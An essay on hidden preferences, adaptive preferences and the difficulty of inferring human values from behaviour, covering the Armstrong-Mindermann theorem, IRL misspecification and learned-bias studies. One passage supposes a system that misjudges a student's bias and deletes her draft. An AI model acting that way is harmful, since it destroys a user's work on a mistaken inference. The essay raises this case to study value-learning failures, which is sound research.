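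Lewis's method of listing a separate entry for each circumstance causes few problems when predicting what people will do. Ruth's list can have one entry for rum among disapproving neighbours and another for rum among friends, and an observer needs only the entries for circumstances that will actually arise. Finks cause more trouble, because the entry for the ship's arrival gives what Ruth does once the rum is there, and is the same whether she already had the inclination the day before or acquired it afterwards.

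Masks can also be partial. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* gives the example of bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. The wrap was still a mask even if the glass breaks. By the same reasoning, if a few women find work in a town that disapproves of women working, the disapproval may still be holding others back.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people unintentionally adjust to fit what they can get. His model was Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This process changes the fox's preference, whereas packing a cup leaves it as fragile as it was. Elster distinguished adaptation from deliberately teaching oneself to like what one has, and from learning. Suppose a villager moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If she prefers the country again as soon as she has to move back,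 her preference was probably just following her options. If she still prefers the city, she has more likely learned something about it.

Adaptation matters to economists and philosophers who measure well-being by whether people have what they want. Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), cites a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows. Sen took the figures as a warning that people used to hardship may stop reporting it. He did not think the widows were really so much healthier.

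In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum and Sen both conclude that governments should consider what people are able to do and be, not only how satisfied they are.

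We can't tell from the women's later protests what they had wanted before. Perhaps they had always minded the dirty water but saw no use in complaining. Perhaps they had minded when young and then grown resigned. Or they may not have wanted clean water until they learned that a village like theirs could have it. Supplying clean water is equally justified in all three cases, because dirty water makes people ill whatever they think of it. But a researcher who wanted to know how many other quiet villages contained hidden discontent would need to know which explanation was right.

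Serene Khader warns against assuming that people who accept a bad arrangement have come to like it. A woman who lets her husband eat first may have accepted the best arrangement available to her. If so, she still wants more food, but her circumstances hide that wish. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Applying this definition requires a view of what flourishing is, which no record of behaviour can provide.

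Other philosophers defend adapted preferences. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, provided the person endorses them on reflection. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might come to love teaching over the next ten years. A friend who insisted that she still really wanted to perform, and that the injury was only masking it, would be wrong, because her new preference is her own even though the injury led to it.

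### What happens when the constraint goes

The obvious evidence is how quickly people respond. If Ruth had the inclination all along, we would expect her to drink heavily from the first evenings. If the rum creates it, her drinking should increase gradually. If she lost it years ago, she should hardly respond at first, though the inclination might come back.

All of these predictions have exceptions. Someone with a hidden inclination may need weeks to discover that she likes rum. She may also hold back because she expects the ship to leave, or because another obstacle remains. An adapted preference can also reverse instantly. If the branch bends and the fox eats the grapes immediately, he may have wanted them all along and disparaged them to save face, or he may have sincerely despised them until they came within reach. By Elster's own criterion, an adaptive preference changes back when the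 options do, so a quick response fits either explanation. The Saudi men who changed their choices within one session probably had no time for a slow change of values, but a fast one is harder to rule out.

Even when the speed of a response is informative, it may be only weak evidence. Suppose that masked preferences appear within a week in eight cases out of ten, and adapted ones in four out of ten. A quick response then only doubles the odds that the preference was masked. Estimating those rates would also require cases in which somebody already knew whether the preference was masked or adapted.

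A better test compares people who have lived under the same constraint for different lengths of time. Suppose the hire company removes the device that limits its cars to 90 km/h, and customers who had driven with it for a week now average 115, while those who had driven with it for ten years average 95. If the device had only been masking their preferences, the length of time should have made no difference. The gap suggests that the long-term customers changed, but it could also mean that customers who loved speed went to another company years ago. Assigning the device at random for different periods, and following everyone who started, would rule out that second explanation. It would not show whether ten slow years had changed what the drivers wanted or only how confident they felt at 115.

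Records from before the constraint help too, and the drivers may have them. Ruth doesn't, because there was never any rum.

If people try to get round a constraint, that is good evidence that they still want what it keeps from them. A fox who keeps jumping for the grapes still wants them. A lack of effort is much weaker evidence that the wish is gone, because a fox who knows he can't jump that high will lie down in the shade whether or not he wants the grapes. Anonymous questions can reveal some wishes that people keep to themselves, but a person who has adapted and a person who never cared would both truthfully answer that they don't mind.

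### Whether there was anything to find

The difficulty so far has been finding evidence of whether Ruth had the inclination before the ship, which assumes that she either had it or didn't. Some philosophers question that assumption. Michael Dummett imagined a man named Jones, now dead, who never met danger in his life, and asked whether Jones must have been either brave or not brave. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* sets out two answers. A behaviourist, who thinks bravery is nothing more than brave behaviour in danger, holds that neither "Jones was brave" nor "Jones was not brave" is true. A realist replies that brave behaviour is only the best evidence of bravery, and that there must have been a fact about whether Jones was brave, even if nobody could find it out.

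The answer may also be mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three ways someone may fail to rank a pair of options. Sometimes the options are too different for the person ever to rank them, as with the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda. Sometimes there is one ranking, which the person has yet to discover through reflection or experience. In other cases several rankings are possible, and nothing yet determines which one the person will reach. Perhaps Ruth would come to love rum if she first drank it at a feast and to loathe it if she first drank it at a funeral. If so, she would have had no preference about rum to discover before either event.

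Economists have their own version of the dispute. If preferences are nothing more than choices, an unexpressed preference is a contradiction. Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* explains why few economists can hold this view consistently. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. Anyone who says their preferences differ has to mention their beliefs, which are the kind of hidden mental state that behaviourists had hoped to do without.

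Guala argues that preferences are dispositions rather than states of mind. He says they depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes, which is why economists can apply the same theory to a shopper and a committee. On this view, Tony can like Vesuvio even when he isn't acting on that liking, just as a glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard.

The word "prefer" is ambiguous. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober, though she would have loved some wine. Fanciullo says that she has a genuine preference for the wine, which attracts her, and a behavioural preference for the water, which she is most motivated to drink given her promise. Her choice reveals the behavioural preference but hides the genuine one. Two observers may therefore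 agree about all of Jill's mental states but disagree about what she prefers, because they use the word in different senses.

### The inner rational agent

Jill's promise is a reason she accepts, but many economists are more interested in preferences that people fail to act on because of a mistake. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat that as the person's true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have studied the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent inside is rational without describing how it thinks.

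An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the problem. Some students received a mug and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Students in both groups could go home with a mug or with cash, yet the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The usual explanation is that people weigh losing something more heavily than gaining it, but this doesn't show which figure is the mistake. Taking a cup out of its packing shows how fragile it is, but there is no similar way to isolate a student's valuation of the mug, because the student must consider it as something to give up, as something to gain, or in some third way that would also need justifying.

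Infante and colleagues accept that mistakes are easy to identify in some cases. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a household that picks an expensive one has presumably made a mistake, since almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Unlike mugs and snacks, the tariffs have an objective ranking, by price.

DesRoches's reply, *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, takes up the case of Joe, who must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Hausman had argued that if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he truly prefers the fruit. Infante and colleagues answered that Joe may also value small pleasures and acting on impulse, and give these more weight when he is looking at the cake than when he is looking in the mirror. This raises the question of why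 the weights he gives them in front of the mirror should determine what he truly prefers.

DesRoches answers that some people have a commitment that is stable across settings, that they feel strongly about, and that they approve of on reflection. If Joe is committed to his health in this way and has made a plan to eat well, his preference for fruit is psychologically real even when he chooses cake. He needs only the ordinary ability to make plans, not a perfectly rational agent inside him.

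This is a good defence of some hidden preferences, and DesRoches does not claim that it covers every choice. Using it, an observer can look for signs such as a plan that Joe made in advance and regrets breaking. But the students had no plans about mugs, and Ruth has none about rum. Fanciullo also raises the worry that an idealised version of a person may have quite different interests from the actual person, so giving people what their perfectly rational selves would want could mean giving them things they don't care about.

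### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further. He argues that to say a person has certain preferences is to interpret that person for some purpose, not to report a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how people predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong's purpose is instead to work out what someone wants in order to provide it, and he argues that the interpretation that predicts best need not be the one that serves this purpose.

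People rarely notice that they are interpreting one another's behaviour. According to Armstrong, evolution gave them a shared capacity for empathy, so they tend to interpret one another in the same way, and doing so feels like plain observation. He imagines a superintelligent AI that can predict everything people do and still concludes that they are perfectly rational, and he thinks it would not be wrong. His view rests on a theorem about planners and rewards, by which very different combinations of values and errors can produce the same behaviour.

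Armstrong's argument doesn't rule out knowing how much Ruth would drink if there were rum. That is a question about behaviour, and the AI he imagines could answer it. The critics of the inner rational agent don't object to the question either. Only someone who agrees with the behaviourist about Jones would deny that it had an answer before the ship came. The deeper disagreement starts once she is drinking. The doctor then has to decide whether the rum is what she wants or a lapse from what she wants, and so whether taking it away would thwart her or help her. Armstrong would say that the doctor cannot settle this from her behaviour without choosing how to interpret her.

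His argument is strong when behaviour is the only evidence. But a shared way of interpreting people need not be arbitrary. If Ruth hides the bottle from herself every night and begs the doctor to lock it up, nearly everyone will think she wants to stop, and a doctor who agrees has a reason to act on that. An AI system that lacked this shared way of interpreting people would need to get it from somewhere.

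### Traits that would show nowhere

Ruth's inclination is hidden only in the environments her neighbour has seen. People sometimes suggest traits that are hidden more completely. Suppose Bird's irascible man always restrains himself, even when he is drunk, exhausted, alone or among strangers. If no provocation could overcome his restraint, it is unclear what makes him irascible.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject a claim of this kind. Some philosophers had proposed that people have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule, such as the rule for addition, and that their other dispositions mask it when they make errors. Handfield and Bird reply that some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person, so the supposed disposition is not there to be masked. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues by contrast that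 anyone who accepts finks and masks, and who thinks that typical dispositions are intrinsic, should accept that a thing can contain its own finks and masks. Turyn's example of an internal mask is drunkenness, which interferes with a person's abilities only until it wears off.

Whether a trait is hidden depends largely on what counts as behaviour. The man who bites his tongue may have a racing pulse or complain to his wife that evening, while a placid man would not. His irascibility is then visible to anyone who takes his pulse or talks to his wife. If the two men would not differ in any of these ways in any circumstances, they have, by definition, the same disposition. One of them could still seethe inside, just as every hour of Ines's life could be a little better than her choices reveal. But that is a claim about what he feels, and no new environment could test it by changing what he does.

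It is therefore fair to ask anyone who says a person has a hidden trait in what situation it would show. Ruth's would show if a barrel of rum washed ashore and there were no sailors around to put her off.

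## Why a full record of behaviour does not separate values from errors

Suppose the doctor on Ruth's island had a complete written record of what she would do at every feast and funeral, with and without rum, and how she would answer every question. Masking could no longer hide anything from him, because it only hides entries in this record. He could predict Ruth perfectly, but he might still not know whether her behaviour with rum reflects her values or an error, and so whether to lock the rum up.

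A full record of Ruth's behaviour might show that she drinks in the evening when there is a bottle on the table, and hides the bottle the next morning. Most people would say that she wants to stay sober and is weak in the evenings, but she could also want to drink and be foolish in the mornings. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer cannot separate values from errors using behaviour alone, however much of it they know.

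### Any values fit

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the process, rational or not, that turns R into behaviour. If π is her policy, the complete list of what she does, then

p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and wants to find the reward function R. But for any reward function, some planner produces exactly this π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the record does not rule out any reward function.

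That planner describes someone whose wants don't affect what she does. It is part of one of the three "degenerate" pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann list, which fit any policy. The table shows these three pairs for Ruth's two entries, along with a fourth that matches the usual judgement.

| Pair | How she chooses | Drink | Abstain | Hide bottle | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows the list, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
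| Fully rational | Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wants to be sober | Higher reward in the morning, lower in the evening | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row Ruth drinks and then hides the bottle. In the rational pair, whatever she does earns a reward of 1, and the anti-rational pair reverses both the rewards and the planner. A helper who believed the first row would have no reason to do anything for her. One who believed the second would leave her as she is, and one who believed the third would try to prevent everything she does. Only the fourth row gives a reason to keep the bottle away from her in the evenings.

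Any pair can be reversed in the same way. In the reverse of the fourth row, Ruth wants to drink and to have the bottle within reach, acts sensibly in the evening and makes a mistake every morning.

### What a helper stands to lose

A helper who doesn't know R might look for a plan that does tolerably well whatever R is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a limit on how well such a plan can do, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that result to their own problem.

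Suppose the true reward function is the one with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If the helper's plan earns G, its regret, or shortfall from the best, is M − G. If the true rewards have the opposite sign, the plan earns −G and the best possible total is −m, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret any plan could have, so at least one of them is at least half that. For example, if the best total is 10 and the worst is −10, a plan that earns 4 has a regret of 6, or 14 if the rewards are reversed.

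The doctor's guess about rationing was subject to a similar bound, but in that case he could have learned what he needed to know by seeing what she did with a bottle of rum. Here he has already seen that, so the same test would not help him.

This is a worst case that gives the Ruth with reversed values as much weight as the ordinary Ruth, and anyone who dismisses the reversed version needs a reason.

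### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reason is that she sounds contrived, and people generally prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. Adding one instruction to a program for any pair that fits Ruth therefore gives a program for her behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. If that shortest program is a million bits long, the indifferent pair needs those million bits and a short line that makes the planner ignore the reward. The other two degenerate pairs need only slightly more, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a Ruth who wants the opposite of what everyone thinks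 is almost as simple as the Ruth they have in mind.

Measuring the simplicity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the fully rational pair has a very simple planner. The results do depend on the programming language, and someone could design one that gives the right pair a one-letter name, but they would have to know the right pair first.

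Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair people would accept is much longer than the minimum, because it has to include the size of every error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it may well include people's real wants and weaknesses. In that case the acceptable pair would be about as long as the degenerate ones. But it would also be about as long as its own reverse, so simplicity would still not be enough to determine what Ruth wants.

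Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the argument in terms of information:

H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The pair determines the behaviour, so learning the behaviour removes H(π) of the uncertainty about the pair and leaves the difference. If the four rows of Ruth's table were the only candidates and were equally likely, two bits would remain, the answers to two yes-or-no questions, and neither answer is in her record. If the doctor also knew her planner, Gorman and Armstrong hold, he could work out her values, leaving aside any preference that would make no difference to action in any conceivable circumstance.

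Observation alone cannot supply the missing information. It has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake.

### An unused lift

Observing someone in new environments can resolve masking and most of the potential shaping that left Ines's rewards undetermined. It can't separate values from errors, because the competing pairs of values and errors predict the same behaviour in every environment. Masking and this problem can both arise in the same person.

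The man who takes the stairs to his office now has a working lift but still never uses it. He may dislike lifts or climb the stairs out of habit. Or, unknown to the observer, the lift may need a card that nobody gave him. Two changes in his circumstances would distinguish between these explanations.

| Why he takes the stairs | Same building, once he has a card | First day in a new building, with a card |
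|---|---|---|
| He had no card | Lift | Lift |
| He dislikes lifts | Stairs | Stairs |
| Habit | Stairs | Lift |

Suppose he keeps climbing in the old building and takes the lift in the new one. The observer has now discovered a habit. The habit may be a mistake, if he wants a quicker journey and never stops to think about it, or it may be part of what he wants, if he values a routine that spares him from thinking. Asking him adds to the record, but his answer needs interpreting too. If he says that the lift would be quicker but he is fine as he is, he may be content or he may be making excuses. An assistant that reminded him about the lift every morning would help him if he were making excuses but annoy him if he were content.

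### What people take for granted about each other

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people judge what others want all the time and usually agree about cases like Ruth's. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which could supply the information missing from behaviour.

Such assumptions are less reliable where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People can also share an error. For example, readers took essays written to order as evidence of the writers' own views. Most shared judgements also concern familiar situations, while a machine that gives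 people new options may put them in unfamiliar ones.

Another idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls, so the two compare hands. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will probably lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. With a brain, the observer must first work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, which again requires interpretation. For ordinary purposes, it would be easier to watch Alice play when she knew Bob's hand, but interpreting her behaviour there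 also requires normative assumptions.

### A few labelled mistakes

People make too many assumptions about one another for anyone to write them all down, but a machine might need only a few. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a handful of examples, such as one case of a bias and the general rule that people are at least weakly rational. The system uses these to learn roughly what preferences and biases are. It can then interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information than the labels.

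In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the labels don't help a system tell preferences from biases. Letting an irrelevant number affect a price is formally very close to having a taste, and it has little in common with racial prejudice or hindsight bias. A few examples might therefore not show a system how to separate the two categories. Reading more would not necessarily help, because a system that can't yet tell a preference from a bias may treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour. He stresses that a more intelligent system would have the same difficulty, since the categories are poorly separated.

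Language models now discuss biases much as people do, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario in familiar cases. That evidence helps little in cases like the man's routine, where people would disagree about the label.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, on the grounds that biases often affect the two differently. Ruth drinks, but she might approve of a doctor who locked up the bottle. The comparison would show that she is inconsistent. Treating her approval as the better guide to her values is still an assumption, though one that many people would accept in her case.

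### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner in advance, usually a perfect or noisy one. Their results then depend on how much a wrong assumption affects them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors each model tolerates, assuming unlimited data.

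A learner that assumes perfect planning has no guarantee of inferring preferences correctly if the person plans imperfectly in any way. A learner that assumes the usual noisy planner will still identify the best plans if the person takes the best actions most often, whatever form the noise takes. But to rank all plans correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. Neither learner can safely be wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor.

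In later work, Skalse and Abate asked whether a small mistake at least leads to a small error, and found that it need not. Ines, choosing between her kitchen and her study, shows why. The logarithm of her odds of turning left was x + βy, for a liking x for turning left, a preference y for the kitchen and a discount factor β. Suppose β is really 0.91, a learner assumes 0.90, and the logarithm is 0.5, so that she turns left 62% of the time. The learner could settle on x = 90.5 and y = −100, since

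90.5 − 0.90 × 100 = 0.5.

That fits her behaviour perfectly. But if a robot takes over this reward function and plans with the correct discount factor, it gets

90.5 − 0.91 × 100 = −0.5,

and always turns right. An error of 0.01 has reversed the plan.

A learner that considered only modest rewards would avoid far-fetched explanations, such as an intense love of left turns that almost exactly offsets an intense dislike of kitchens. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the worst results, provided the true reward is still allowed. Their theorems show that a good answer isn't guaranteed without such a restriction, but not how often a bad one would occur in practice.

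*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a learner with a correct model of people's errors inferred more about preferences from some irrational people than from rational ones. For example, a far-sighted walker might pass a small café on the way to a better one whether or not she likes the small one, while a short-sighted walker who likes it stops there, revealing her preference.

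### Learning the errors from data

Since the right model is so valuable and a wrong one so risky, it seems natural to learn the planner from data as well, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she misjudged the time. A system that instead explained her behaviour by impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

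Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of people moving around grids, including impatient, overconfident and short-sighted ones. They trained a neural network to learn how these people planned, then used it to infer what the people wanted. The theorem rules out doing this with no assumptions, so one version received some tasks with known rewards, and another started from a network trained to plan almost perfectly. The table shows the reward from acting on each learner's conclusions, as a share of the maximum.

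| Learner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes noisy planning | 80% |
| Learns the planner, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learns the planner, with neither | 3% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of a simulated person who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Its planner and reward function together fitted the behaviour well, but the reward function on its own was almost useless.

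Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but it made planning less precise. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that had known rewards recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

Later work has largely removed that obstacle. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples where both are known. On the same grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked for a simulated robot arm on a pick-and-place task, although the demonstrations only reached towards the goal. An arm trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with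 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

The system still has to be trained on known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues had these because their tasks were simulated. Their guarantee also requires the people in the examples to behave like those the system will later meet. Nobody has a list of Ruth's true rewards, and to write one, somebody would have to decide whether her evenings or her mornings were the mistake, which is what the system was supposed to find out.

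The doctor could get around this by setting Ruth puzzles for a prize. He could fairly safely assume that she wants the prize, so her wrong answers would show what kinds of mistakes she makes. But Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so her mistakes with puzzles might reveal little about whether she is making a mistake when she pours the rum.
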